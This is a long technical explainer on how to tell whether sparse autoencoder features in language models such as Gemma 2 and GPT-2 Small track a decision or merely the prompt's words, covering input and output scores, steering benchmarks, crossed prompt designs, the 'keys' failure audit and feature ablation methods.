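
Gemma 2's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, so a token's rank hardly affects the output score. For a token ranked 100th, the score still counts 99.96% of its probability. In practice, the output score is close to the probability of the most likely token on the list, and the probabilities of the other nineteen need not increase.

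Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B (2,600 and 4,200 features). The layer pattern mentioned earlier comes from these scores. Input scores were high only in the first half of the layers, and output scores only in the last third. In between, both were low, so the lens tokens there matched neither what activated the features nor what the features produced.

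In one of their examples, a feature in layer 8 has five spellings of "primary" at the top of its list of promoted tokens, an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When they strengthened it moderately after "She saw a", the model wrote about a teacher. When they strengthened it further, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The later layers used the feature as information about the input.

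A feature in layer 22 has spellings of "hair" at the top of its list of promoted tokens, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Strengthening the feature by a suitable amount made the model write about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. Strengthening it too much made the model write "hair" over and over.

Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. One that did, in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, activates on "contact" and has "contact" at the top of its list of promoted tokens, but strengthening it produced "lenses", which is further down the list. Another, for "long", produced "term". Arad and colleagues checked this pattern with pointwise mutual information, which measures whether two words appear together more often than by chance. Features with input scores of at least 0.1 tended to produce words that commonly occur next to their top token, whatever their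 output score.

This check matters when a question lists its possible answers. In a prompt that ends with "yes or no", a feature that detects "yes" followed by "or" could promote "no" just because "no" usually comes next. The feature would affect the output, but the effect would come from the wording and be the same whichever answer was right.

A feature can record what the prompt says and still get a low input score. For example, a feature that activates on a sentence about company policy and promotes "accept" would score zero. The score also depends on the model using the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate matrices, an early feature that detects "yes" should usually get a low score because the lens doesn't list "yes" among its promoted tokens. Arad and colleagues tested only Gemma 2, so models with separate matrices may need a different score.

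### What the output score adds to steering

Arad and colleagues developed the output score to choose features for steering. They measured steering by how often the top twenty lens tokens appeared in the generated text. On this measure, features with output scores of at least 0.9 did about twice as well as unselected ones. Discarding the same number of features at random did not help significantly. Selecting by output score also helped when they considered only later layers, so the score carries information beyond a feature's depth. But the measure counts the same tokens that raise the output score, so some agreement between the two is inevitable.

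Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) provide a more independent test in *AxBench*, a benchmark that compares ways of making a model include a given concept in its reply. They took 500 concepts per layer from automatic descriptions of published features. For each concept, a judge model gave the replies separate scores from 0 to 2 for including the concept, addressing the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply that scores zero on any of them gets zero overall. They chose the steering strength using five instructions and scored the method on five others.

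In the original results, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and the difference between average vectors for texts with and without the concept also worked better than the autoencoder features. The table gives the scores for Gemma-2-9B, including those from the rerun by Arad and colleagues.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained on labelled examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
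| Difference between averages | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder features, original run | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, rerun without filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder features, rerun with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The filtered features scored about three times as high as the features in the original run, but part of that gain came from the rerun, where scores were already higher before filtering. Within the rerun, the filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered scores differ between the two runs because they sampled different instructions or because the judge model is unstable. The filtered average also covers only the concepts whose features passed the filter, whereas the averages for the other methods cover all 500.

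Another AxBench result shows more directly that features can be much better at detecting a concept without being better at producing it. Wu and colleagues tried choosing, for each concept, the feature whose activation best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. Across four layers of the two Gemma models, this raised the average detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the average steering score went from 0.165 to 0.157. Wu and colleagues caution that the automatic descriptions tend to name single words rather than abstract ideas, which may have put the features at a disadvantage.

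The filter may not work in every model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, applied it to layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and found no gain. Averaged over different shares of retained features, it did about 6% worse than no filter. They used a different judge, different instructions and a different rule for choosing the strength, so their finding doesn't refute the result on the larger model. Still, researchers should check again whether the output score is useful in each new model.

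Even where the filter works, a high output score shows only what a feature can do, not whether the model used it in a particular decision. Suppose the most active feature after "In my experience," has an activation of 50. The test then raises the activation of the feature under study by 500, while its activation on the supplier prompt might be 4. At 4, the feature may contribute almost nothing, or later layers may cancel its contribution.

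The output score can also miss features that matter. Suppose strengthening a feature raises the logit of "accept" by 5. After "In my experience,", "accept" is so unlikely that its probability rises only from 0.001% to about 0.15%, and the output score is close to zero. In an evenly balanced choice between "accept" and "decline", the same increase would raise the probability of "accept" from 50% to 99%. A researcher studying one decision could keep the procedure but measure the change in the logit margin on a prompt that asks for that decision.

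### Describing the two ends separately

Both of these scores use the lens list, so neither can detect an effect on tokens outside it. Liu and colleagues avoid this limitation with DAFI, a language model agent with tools for running experiments on features. For each feature, DAFI writes separate descriptions of what activates the feature, what the feature promotes, and how the two are connected. It then tests all three descriptions and revises those that fail, for up to ten rounds.

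They rejected the lens list (which they call vocabulary projection) as ground truth for what a feature promotes, because its reliability changes with depth. In shallow layers, the listed tokens often resemble the ones that activate the feature, so the list can just restate the input. In deep layers, the list is closer to the effect of strengthening the feature. In the middle layers, neither the lens nor the activating text describes that effect reliably.

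DAFI therefore strengthens a feature in text where it is already active and records the change $\Delta(v)$ in each token's logit. It keeps up to 30 tokens that rise most ($T^+$) and up to 30 that fall most ($T^-$). A judge model then sets $m_v = 1$ for every token that fits the description and $m_v = 0$ for the rest. The description's score is

$$S_{\text{desc}} = \frac{\sum_{v\in T^+} m_v\,\Delta(v) - \sum_{v\in T^-} m_v\,|\Delta(v)|}{\sum_{v\in T^+}\Delta(v)}$$

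A description that covers all the rising tokens and none of the falling ones scores 1. A vague description such as "common English words" would cover many tokens of both kinds, so the subtraction lowers its score.

Liu and colleagues compared DAFI with Token Change, an earlier method that describes a feature using the tokens whose probabilities change when the feature is strengthened. They used 20 features from each of five layers of Gemma-2-2B.

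| Layer | Token Change | DAFI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.108 | 0.637 |
| 6 | 0.270 | 0.651 |
| 12 | 0.194 | 0.617 |
| 18 | 0.355 | 0.696 |
| 24 | 0.461 | 0.733 |

Token Change does worst in the first layer and best in the last, while DAFI's scores vary much less. The comparison doesn't include the lens, so it is stronger evidence for repeated testing than for the specific criticism of the lens. That criticism does fit the high input scores that Arad and colleagues found in early layers.

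DAFI's scores in layers 0 and 6 are compatible with the near-zero output scores there. An output score near zero means that none of the lens tokens became likely, but other tokens may still have gained probability. One feature in layer 0 activates on Mswati III and Swaziland and promotes "Prince", "Royal" and "King". Another, in layer 6, activates on trucks and promotes "load" and "freight". Early features can thus have describable effects when they are strong, even though their lens tokens predict those effects poorly.

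Both descriptions passed their tests for 215 of 250 features, and Liu and colleagues compared the two meanings for each of these. The meanings were equivalent for 29.3% of the features, such as a layer-24 feature that activates on building materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone". They were different but related for 63.7%, such as a layer-12 feature that activates on tourism and promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia". They had no clear connection for the remaining 7%, such as a layer-0 feature that activates on "progress" and promotes the British forms "whilst" and "enquiry".

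These shares are rough because a language model helped assign the categories, and two human raters agreed on the category for only 70% of 40 sampled features. Still, the majority is large enough to warrant caution about any single label for a feature.

### How common token features are

A new candidate is more worrying if many features in the dictionary just stand for words. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in a widely used set of autoencoders for GPT-2 Small mainly rebuild common single tokens, and that almost 70% rebuild common pairs.

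They attribute this to the training data. Some short word sequences are more than a million times as frequent as others, so an autoencoder can greatly reduce its training error in rebuilding vectors by devoting features to the frequent ones. Consistent with this, the autoencoders rebuilt frequent tokens more accurately than rare ones. A feature for "yes" may therefore exist because the word is common in the training text rather than because the language model has an internal variable for agreeing.

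Later layers have this problem too. Dooms and Wilhelm compared the residual stream at the end of many prompts with the stream that single tokens produce on their own. Even in Gemma 2B, more than 20% of the prompt vectors at every layer, including the last, were closest to the single-token vector for the prompt's final token or a near-identical spelling. A late feature may therefore also respond to the current token, even if its lens list shows words that usually follow that token.

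Their remedy is to give the autoencoder a lookup table with one vector $b_t$ for every token:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + b_t$$

The table supplies the part of the vector that the current token alone would predict, so the features can represent the context. In the resulting dictionaries, fewer than 5% of the features activated on any single token presented alone. In a blind rating of 20 features per dictionary, the average complexity rose from 1.1 to 2.9 for one design and from 1.7 to 3.0 for another, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). Dooms and Wilhelm call these ratings preliminary. They tried the method only on GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, and most published dictionaries don't have such a table.

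With an ordinary dictionary, one can test for token features by giving the model a single token with no other text and checking which features activate. If a candidate activates on "yes" alone, it can activate without a question or a decision. Unlike the input score, this test doesn't depend on the lens, so it also works in models with separate matrices.

Liu and colleagues ran such a scan over nearly the whole vocabulary of Gemma-2-2B, about 256,000 tokens. One layer-18 feature activated mostly on "the" in the stored example sentences, but the scan showed that it also activated on Italian forms such as "Nella" and related words in other languages. An input score based only on the stored sentences would have missed them.

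A lack of response is weaker evidence than a response. Another feature in the same layer responded to no token tested alone, but it responded to 39 tokens when they followed "Despite", including "flawless" and "manageable". Tests of an answer word should therefore also include the word after short phrases that precede it in the prompt, such as "accept or".

### Which combinations call for suspicion

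A feature's layer and two scores together indicate how likely its promoted tokens are to be just the words it detects. Arad and colleagues use a cutoff of 0.1 for both scores in part of their analysis, which is a reasonable starting point in Gemma 2. The table assumes a shared matrix.

| Layers | Input score | Output score | Suspicion | Likely reason for the lens list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | High | Near zero | Very high | The feature detects the listed word |
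| Any | High | High | High | The feature detects the word and promotes it or its usual neighbours |
| Middle | Low | Low | Unresolved | The list describes neither end well |
| Last third | Low | Near zero | Moderate | The list may not match the feature's effect |
| Last third | Low | High | Lower | The feature can produce the listed word |

For a feature in the first row, the appearance of "yes" in its list of promoted tokens should not count as evidence about the decision. Any argument that the feature affects the decision through later layers needs other evidence.

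Features with two high scores are easy to misjudge, because a test that strengthens them a lot will show that they change the output. It helps to check which words become more likely. If strengthening a feature that detects "accept" mostly raises the probability of "or" or "decline", the feature is probably continuing a familiar phrase.

A low score in the middle layers is a reason to drop a feature's label but keep the feature. Its description should instead come from the text that activates it and from measured changes in the margin.

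The last row is the most favourable, but such a feature may still only write the answer late in the computation. It may also activate on a phrase that the input score doesn't count, such as an instruction to approve every renewal. If the model has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, a low input score shouldn't lower suspicion that the feature records the prompt until the feature has also stayed inactive on the answer word alone and on the short phrases around it.

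## Separating the wording of the prompt from the decision

Giving the model only the answer word tests whether that word can activate a feature. A full prompt also contains facts, instructions and a question, any of which could activate the feature. In ordinary data these correlate with the answer, because the model usually accepts when the prompt mentions a reason to accept. To find out what a feature tracks, a researcher needs prompts in which the wording, the facts and the model's choice vary independently.

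### Crossing content with choice

The table lists six changes to the supplier prompt, in which company policy is to accept any renewal without a price rise. For each change, it gives the expected activity of four idealized features. The "choice feature" is active whenever the model is going to accept, whatever word it has to use to say so.

| Change to the prompt | Model's answer | Detects the word "accept" | Holds the policy | Choice feature | Writes "accept" |
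|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | accept | Active | Active | Active | Active |
| Same policy, but the supplier raises the price | decline | Active | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| No policy, but the manager wants to keep this supplier | accept | Active | Inactive | Active | Active |
| "Yes or no" replaces "accept or decline" | yes | Inactive | Active | Active | Inactive |
| "Yes or no", the price rises, and the supplier "does not accept returns" | no | Active | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
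| "1" means accept and "2" means decline | 1 | Active | Active | Active | Inactive |
| "2" means accept and "1" means decline | 2 | Active | Active | Active | Inactive |

On the original prompt all four features look the same, but no two of them have the same pattern across the whole set. Swapping the labels also exposes features that promote a label. A feature that promotes "1" would be active when "1" means accept and inactive when "2" does, although the model makes the same choice both times. (Letters and numbers as answers bring artefacts of their own, which need separate screening.)

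The hardest prompts to write keep the content but change the model's choice. Something else in the prompt has to change, such as the price, and the new wording could itself affect the feature. One remedy is to give the model unrelated reasons to decline in different prompts, such as a price rise, missed deliveries or a spending freeze. If the feature's activation changes in the same way each time, the change probably reflects the choice rather than the wording.

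Rerunning the same prompt doesn't help separate its wording from the decision if the model answers immediately, because the model's internal vector at the answer position is the same each time, even when random sampling produces a different answer. A reasoning model may write different reasoning on each run, so its vector at that position can differ.

It also makes sense to sort the prompts by the answer the model gave rather than the answer the researcher intended. Prompts that the model gets wrong are especially useful, because the model's choice then differs from the answer the prompt supports.

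Subject-verb agreement is a simple example of this design. After "The letter from the manager", the verb should be "was". Changing "letter" to "letters" changes the verb to "were", while changing "manager" to "managers" does not. Using neither change, either one, or both gives four prompts whose words line up position by position. A feature that detects plural nouns will respond to both changes, whereas a feature for the number of the verb will respond only to the change to "letter".

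Even careful prompts can differ in ways their author did not intend. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, looked for features that separate good reasoning from bad. They took 1,000 solution attempts with a high reward and 1,000 with a low one, and trained an autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these texts. A subset of the features separated the two groups clearly. But a simple classifier that saw only the words and phrases in the text also separated them, with an AUC of 0.75 on new examples. (AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

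Much of the difference was that high-reward attempts were more often finished: 99% of them had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of low-reward attempts. A classifier that used only the length, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether there was a boxed answer reached 0.70, although this varied a lot between subsets of the data.

Before looking at any features, a researcher can train a classifier to predict the model's choice from the prompt's text. Its accuracy will rarely fall to chance, because the choice depends on the text. But the words it relies on show what else varies with the choice. If the "accept" prompts are also longer, for example, the researcher can balance the lengths.

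### A worked example

Suppose a feature has the following average activations, where the "content" is the policy, A is "accept" and B is "decline". The numbers are invented.

| | Model chooses A | Model chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Content present | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| Content absent | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Now suppose that 90% of the A cases and 10% of the B cases contain the content, as might happen in prompts that nobody has balanced. The average activation for each choice is then

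$$\text{A: } 0.9\times 8.1 + 0.1\times 0.3 = 7.32$$

$$\text{B: } 0.1\times 7.9 + 0.9\times 0.2 = 0.97$$

The feature is more than seven times as active when the model accepts, a difference of 6.35. It would rank near the top of any list of features ordered by their association with the choice. Yet with the content held fixed, its activation differs between the choices by only 0.2 when the policy is present and 0.1 when it is absent.

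One can split the raw difference into a part that comes from the content and a part that goes with the choice. Write $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the shares of A and B cases that contain the content. Then

$$\bar f_A - \bar f_B = (p_A - p_B)\,D_{\text{content}} + D_{\text{choice}}$$

$D_{\text{content}}$, the average effect of adding the content, is the mean of 7.8 (among A cases) and 7.7 (among B cases), or 7.75. $D_{\text{choice}}$ is the average difference between the choices with the content held fixed. If A and B are equally common, the content is present in half of all cases, so this is the mean of 0.2 and 0.1, or 0.15. The content therefore accounts for 0.8 × 7.75 = 6.2 of the 6.35, and the choice accounts for the remaining 0.15.

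A balanced design makes $p_A$ and $p_B$ equal, so the content part disappears. It also makes the estimate more precise. The unbalanced data has 100 A cases and 100 B cases, but only ten of the B cases contain the policy. If activations within each cell have a standard deviation of 2, the difference in mean activation between A and B cases that contain the policy has a standard error of 0.67. With 50 prompts in every cell, the standard error is 0.4, which is too large to distinguish a difference of 0.2 from zero but small enough to rule out one near 6.

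The table could also have shown 8.1 in one cell and about 0.3 in the other three, if the feature were active only when the policy is present and the model accepts. Such a feature might represent that the policy applies to this offer, which is closer to a step in the decision than representing the policy itself. An average over the whole table would hide this pattern, so a report should include all four cells.

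### Where in the prompt one reads the feature

A feature has a separate activation at every token, so an average like 8.1 depends on which tokens are included. The models discussed here compute the vector at each position from that token and the ones before it. If the policy comes before the price, the vectors on the policy sentence are identical whether or not the price goes up. A feature measured there will have the same activation in both cases, so it will seem unrelated to the choice even if it represents the choice later in the prompt. The test for a choice feature therefore has to measure it at a position after all the relevant facts, normally the answer position.

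Reading activations only at the answer position can miss a feature that is active on the policy sentence, where later layers use it, but inactive at the end. It is safer to record activations on the words that carry the content, on the answer options in the question, and at the answer position. When paraphrases differ in length, one should match these positions by role rather than by token count.

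Many studies instead reduce a feature's activations across the whole text to one number. Taking the maximum over all tokens gives a feature for "accept" a high score wherever the word appears, even if the feature is inactive when the model answers. Taking the mean understates features that are active on only a few tokens. A feature with an activation of 12 on one token of a 60-token prompt, and zero on the rest, has a mean of 0.2, and the mean falls further as the prompt gets longer.

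The first token needs special care. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examine the unusually large values that language models produce at a few positions, often the first, largely regardless of the text. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, these values make a single direction account for 97% of the variation between vectors. Leaving out the first position reduces that to 3%. In their dictionary for this model, 62 features that help rebuild this direction were active almost only at the first position. The maximum of such a feature over all positions could therefore be the first token's value for every prompt. Dropping the first token solves this in Llama but not in Qwen-2.5-7B, where a single direction still accounts for 99.7% of the variation.

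### The "keys" audit

The clearest published example of a content feature that looks like a cause comes from GPT-2 Small completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) generated 300 such prompts by combining names, places, objects and four sentence patterns. The model gave the right name on 239 (79.7%). Moghadasi and Ghaderi then checked which of the 24,576 features in a published layer-8 dictionary were more active on the 61 failures.

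They ranked the features by Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. Feature 17,491 ranked first with a d of 2.93. Its average activation was 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. Its automatic label described encryption and security keys, which suggested that a computing concept might be interfering with the model's tracking of names.

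A simpler explanation was that the feature could be responding to "the keys", one of the eight objects in the prompts. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys" (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). The feature was active on 42 failures and 3 successes, exactly matching the counts for the "keys" prompts, and was essentially inactive for every other object.

The published averages also let us compare failures and successes with the prompt's content held fixed. Recomputing them over only the prompts where the feature was active gives about 14.9 for the failures and 14.5 for the successes, so the feature was almost as active when the model succeeded on a "keys" prompt as when it failed. This comparison includes only three successes, because content and outcome were so closely linked.

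In one of three further checks, Moghadasi and Ghaderi subtracted the feature's contribution at every token of the 45 "keys" prompts. If the feature had caused the failures, accuracy should have risen. Instead, it fell from 6.7% to 4.4% (from three correct answers to two), and accuracy on the other prompts did not change.

This rules out the simplest account, in which turning off this feature would be enough for the model to succeed, but the feature could still make a smaller contribution. It was one of at least ten features with a d above 2.6, and the others probably respond to "keys" as well, so removing one leaves the rest in place. The failure may also originate before layer 8. Removing the feature could also have changed the margin between the two names without changing any answer. Some failures may not involve the wrong name, because the scoring counted every word except the right name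 as a failure, and a model might well continue "gave the keys to" with "the".

They also tested whether the features improved the prediction of failure. A classifier that used the raw residual stream reached an AUC of 0.929, and one that used the hundred top-ranked features reached 0.927. Feature 17,491 alone reached 0.839. Based on the counts above, a rule that predicts failure whenever the prompt contains "the keys" would reach 0.838, so the feature predicted failure about as well as the phrase did. With the next nine features added, the score was 0.837, which is consistent with all ten carrying the same information.

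When the analysis was repeated with five random seeds, each producing a new set of prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%, but feature 17,491 ranked first in only one run. This is weak evidence against the feature, because the features that replaced it ranked second, third and fifth in the original run, with d values of 2.90, 2.89 and 2.78, and a few different prompts could easily change the order. But we can also conclude little about this particular feature from its top rank in the original run.

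All five runs used the same dictionary, and training another one could change the features. Delisle and Tan took the 50 features whose removal damaged GPT-2 most. On average, 47 of them had no close match in a dictionary that differed only in its random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. These dictionaries kept a fixed number of features active. When the dictionaries were trained with a penalty on the sum of activations instead, all 50 had a match. A claim about a numbered feature may therefore depend on how the dictionary was trained, unlike the effect of the words "the keys" on GPT-2.

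In their audit, Moghadasi and Ghaderi averaged each feature's activation over the last three tokens of the prompt, which hides the position at which the feature was active. In a prompt that ends with "gave the keys to", those tokens include "keys". The feature may have been active only on that word and not at the answer position, in which case it could not have affected the answer directly. They list the lack of an analysis by position as a limitation.

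Most of the apparent link between the features and failure came from one word, "keys". Without the "keys" prompts, 5 features were still significantly associated with failure, compared with 146 before. Part of this drop is due to the smaller number of failures (19 instead of 61), but the largest d also fell from 2.93 to about 1.40.

### Why a dictionary might prefer simple cues

The "keys" prompts confounded a word with an outcome by accident. Ma and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are prone to such confusion because of how they are trained. They model the internal vector for a piece of reasoning as

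$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of a cue that most reasoning text shares, such as the word "wait". The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another, and it is spread at random over $k-1$ other directions. They assume the best case, in which the dictionary $W$ already contains all $k$ directions and these are perpendicular. The sparse code $z$ then minimizes

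$$\|h - Wz\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

Because the directions are perpendicular, one can solve for each coordinate separately. The solution moves every coordinate toward zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue has a single coordinate, which shrinks from $a$ to $a - \lambda/2$. The varying part has $k-1$ coordinates of typical size $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, so they get smaller as the number of directions grows, and eventually almost all of them fall below $\lambda/2$.

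Take $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, so that the two parts start with the same average squared length. The cue's coordinate becomes 0.8, which preserves 64% of its squared length. If the varying part covers four directions, the code preserves about 50% of it. If it covers a hundred, the code preserves about 1%. The general bound on the preserved amount is

$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

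They derive a similar limit for autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of features.

The argument assumes that the cue is the only thing all reasoning has in common. If reasoning also had a stable direction of its own, the sparse code would preserve that direction as easily as the cue. So the theorem explains why a dictionary would favour cues if reasoning is spread out, but it doesn't establish that reasoning is spread out. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments.

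The argument is even weaker for a choice between two answers, such as "accept or decline". A single number can represent that choice, and a model could well store it along one direction. Sparsity gives us no reason to expect a dictionary to miss that direction.

### Inserting the words and writing counterexamples

For the insertion experiments, Ma and colleagues split ordinary web text and reasoning text from two collections into 64-token pieces. They recorded each feature's maximum activation in every piece and kept the 100 features with the largest Cohen's d in favour of reasoning text. They then tried eight ways of inserting the tokens that most activated each feature into the ordinary text, such as putting three at the start or replacing random words, and counted only the one with the largest effect.

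The reported range of 45% to 90% of features covers 14 main combinations of model, layer and dataset and includes features with small effects. At an effect size (d) of 0.2, activations with and without the inserted tokens still overlap by about 92%. The share of features with large effects is much lower, especially in Gemma 2.

| Models | Combinations | Any effect (d of at least 0.2) | Large effect (d of at least 0.8) |
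|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B and 12B) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14 | 45–90% | 23–66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 67–83% | 26–37% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 43–46% | 6–8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 43–56% | 1–2% |

Large effects undermine the reasoning label. In one layer of Gemma-3-12B, the average activation of the candidate features rose from 417 on ordinary text to 550 with the inserted tokens, close to the 558 on reasoning text. However, the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, so a typical piece of text moved less than halfway. Putting the tokens at the start of the text worked best for about 70% of the features in that layer. The measure was the maximum activation over all positions, so these results show that the features were active somewhere in the text, possibly only on the inserted words.

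Some features did not respond to inserted tokens, and for these Ma and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, write counterexamples. It received the feature's top tokens and some reasoning text that activated the feature, and proposed a description of the pattern. It then wrote text of two kinds:

- text without reasoning that fits the pattern, which counted against the feature if the activation exceeded half of its maximum on reasoning text
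- paraphrases of the reasoning text that keep the meaning and change the wording, which counted against the feature if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum

The process ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once there were three valid counterexamples of each kind. None of the 248 features tested in the main combinations qualified as a reasoning feature. One of them, in layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B, was active on reasoning about sharing candy and bananas. It was also active on first-person instructions for assembling a bookshelf ("I first need to determine which board is the bottom piece"), but not on an impersonal paraphrase about dividing 17 candies between two children. The feature seems to respond to the style of someone announcing their next step.

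The paraphrases are the more convincing half of this evidence, because dividing 17 candies between two children is reasoning in any wording, whereas a plan for assembling a bookshelf may involve some reasoning. The test is also very strict, because the language model could learn from failed attempts. The failure of every feature would mean more if some feature already known to track reasoning had passed.

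Ma and colleagues also strengthened three top-ranked features in Gemma-3-12B, adding twice each feature's maximum activation. Accuracy on the science questions of the GPQA benchmark fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% for the three features. Two of these drops are large, although the paper describes the overall result as minimal changes or degradation. But adding so much of almost any direction could disrupt the model, so the drops are weak evidence about the features' normal role.

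Ma and colleagues chose all these features by their activations, not by the logit lens, so the percentages don't carry over to features that promote "accept". One can still use the same procedure on those features, inserting the words that most activate a candidate into prompts where the model declines and paraphrasing the prompts where it accepts. For a decision, one should measure the activation at the answer position instead of the maximum activation.

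### Fixing the feature before writing the controls

In the method of Ma and colleagues, the language model adapts its counterexamples to each feature. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a cleaner order in *Beyond Token Scale*. They first chose one feature for each of five types of reasoning in Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and set an activation cutoff that the feature exceeded on at most 5% of ordinary documents. They then had a language model write two versions of each of 100 held-out passages per type. One version kept the reasoning but removed the typical words, and the other kept words that had activated the features but removed the reasoning.

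"Wait" is a typical word in backtracking, where someone revises a plan after an obstacle. But people can backtrack without saying it ("The route is blocked; let's return and try another"), and it also appears in other contexts ("Please wait by the entrance"). When the typical words were removed, features from two ordinary dictionaries detected fewer than 5% of the backtracking passages, no better than the rate at which the cutoff allowed them to flag unrelated text.

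Wang and colleagues also averaged two rates over the five types: how often the feature detected reasoning without the words, and how often it stayed inactive on the words without reasoning. The ordinary dictionaries scored 46.6% and 25.9%, below the 50% that a feature would score by never activating. The test put these dictionaries at a disadvantage, because the language model chose which words to remove and keep partly from the tokens that had activated them.

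They instead averaged the model's vectors over a passage before encoding them. Features from one such dictionary detected 66% of the backtracking passages without the typical words, which suggests that the model contained information the ordinary features didn't capture. A failed paraphrase test is therefore evidence about a feature and its dictionary, not about what the model represents. Averaging is less suitable for a one-word answer, though, because the model produces it from the vector at a single position.

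### A feature triggered by words may still matter

Language models compute with words, so a feature that responds to a particular word may still drive the decision. Suppose the supplier prompt says "Do not take renewals without a price rise." The answer could depend completely on a feature that detects "not", even though that feature would fail every test for a choice feature. It would activate on any text containing the word, and would stop activating if the prompt were paraphrased with "avoid".

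The reply is correct, and the "keys" audit supports it. The generator picked the objects at random, so the phrase "the keys" itself must cause the higher failure rate. Some part of GPT-2 responds to that phrase and passes on information that changes the answer. Feature 17,491 also activated on the phrase, but removing that feature did not restore the right answers. A table of average activations would not distinguish a feature that changes the answer from one that only responds to the phrase.

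Conversely, a feature can follow the choice through every paraphrase and label swap without affecting it.

Crossed prompts show what a feature tracks, and so what removing it should do. If a feature represents the policy and the model uses it, removing the feature should lower the margin for "accept" in prompts where the policy is the reason to accept. Removing it should make little difference in prompts where the only reason to accept is that the manager wants to keep the supplier.

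## Removing a feature and watching the answer

A researcher can test a prediction like this by ablation, which means running the model with the feature's contribution removed:

1. Run the prompt as usual. Record the vector $x$ at the dictionary's layer, the feature's activation $f_i(x)$ and the margin $M$.
2. Run the prompt again, and at the chosen token positions replace $x$ with $x' = x - f_i(x)\,d_i$.
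3. Let the later layers run, and record the new margin $M'$.
4. Repeat this on many prompts. Report the average of $M - M'$ and the share of prompts on which the answer changes.
5. Do the same with random features that are about equally active at the same positions.

The difference $M - M'$ is the feature's total effect, because the later layers are free to respond.

Step 2 subtracts the feature's contribution from the original vector $x$, so the autoencoder's error $\varepsilon(x)$ stays in place. Setting the feature's activation to zero and replacing $x$ with the decoder's output would also remove the error. Suppose the margin is 1.5 logits in the ordinary run, 0.9 with the full reconstruction and 0.8 with the reconstruction minus the feature. Comparing the first and last runs would attribute 0.7 logits to the feature, when it accounts for only 0.1. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024)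 keep the error in place for this reason in *A is for Absorption*, a study of features that fail to activate where they should.

Step 4 needs both measures because the margin can change without the answer changing. The answer changes most often on prompts where the model is nearly undecided, so a report should include the starting margins.

The random features in step 5 show how much removing any vector of that size moves the margin. Matching them on $f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$, the length of the removed vector, makes sense because two features with the same activation can have decoder directions of different lengths.

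### Zero, mean and resampled values

Setting the activation to zero is only one option. In general, one picks a replacement value $f^*$ and computes

$$x' = x + (f^* - f_i(x))\,d_i$$

Zero ablation sets $f^*$ to 0, mean ablation sets it to the feature's average over a reference set of prompts, and resample ablation sets it to the feature's activation on some other prompt. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes using the constant that harms the model's performance least.

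Most of the debate about these options concerns attention heads. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a component, so there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. A head almost never outputs exactly zero, so zeroing it gives later layers inputs that did not occur in training. A sparse feature, by contrast, is inactive on most tokens, so zero is its usual value. But zero may be unusual for the prompts under study if the feature is active on all of them.

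The options also measure different things. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output on a given input into the head's average output and the deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only the deviation. A feature's activation can be split the same way. In the invented example below, each unit of activation adds 0.2 logits to the margin for "accept", later layers do not respond to the ablation, and the reference prompts are split evenly between the two answers. The last three columns show how much the margin falls on a prompt where the model accepts.

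| Activation when the model accepts | Activation when it declines | Zero | Mean | Resampled from a "decline" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 0.4 | 1.20 | 0.56 | 1.12 |
| 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.20 | 0 | 0 |

Zero ablation gives the two features the same score. The feature in the bottom row promotes "accept" by the same amount on every prompt, so it can't explain why the model accepts one offer and declines another. It may still affect how often the model accepts overall.

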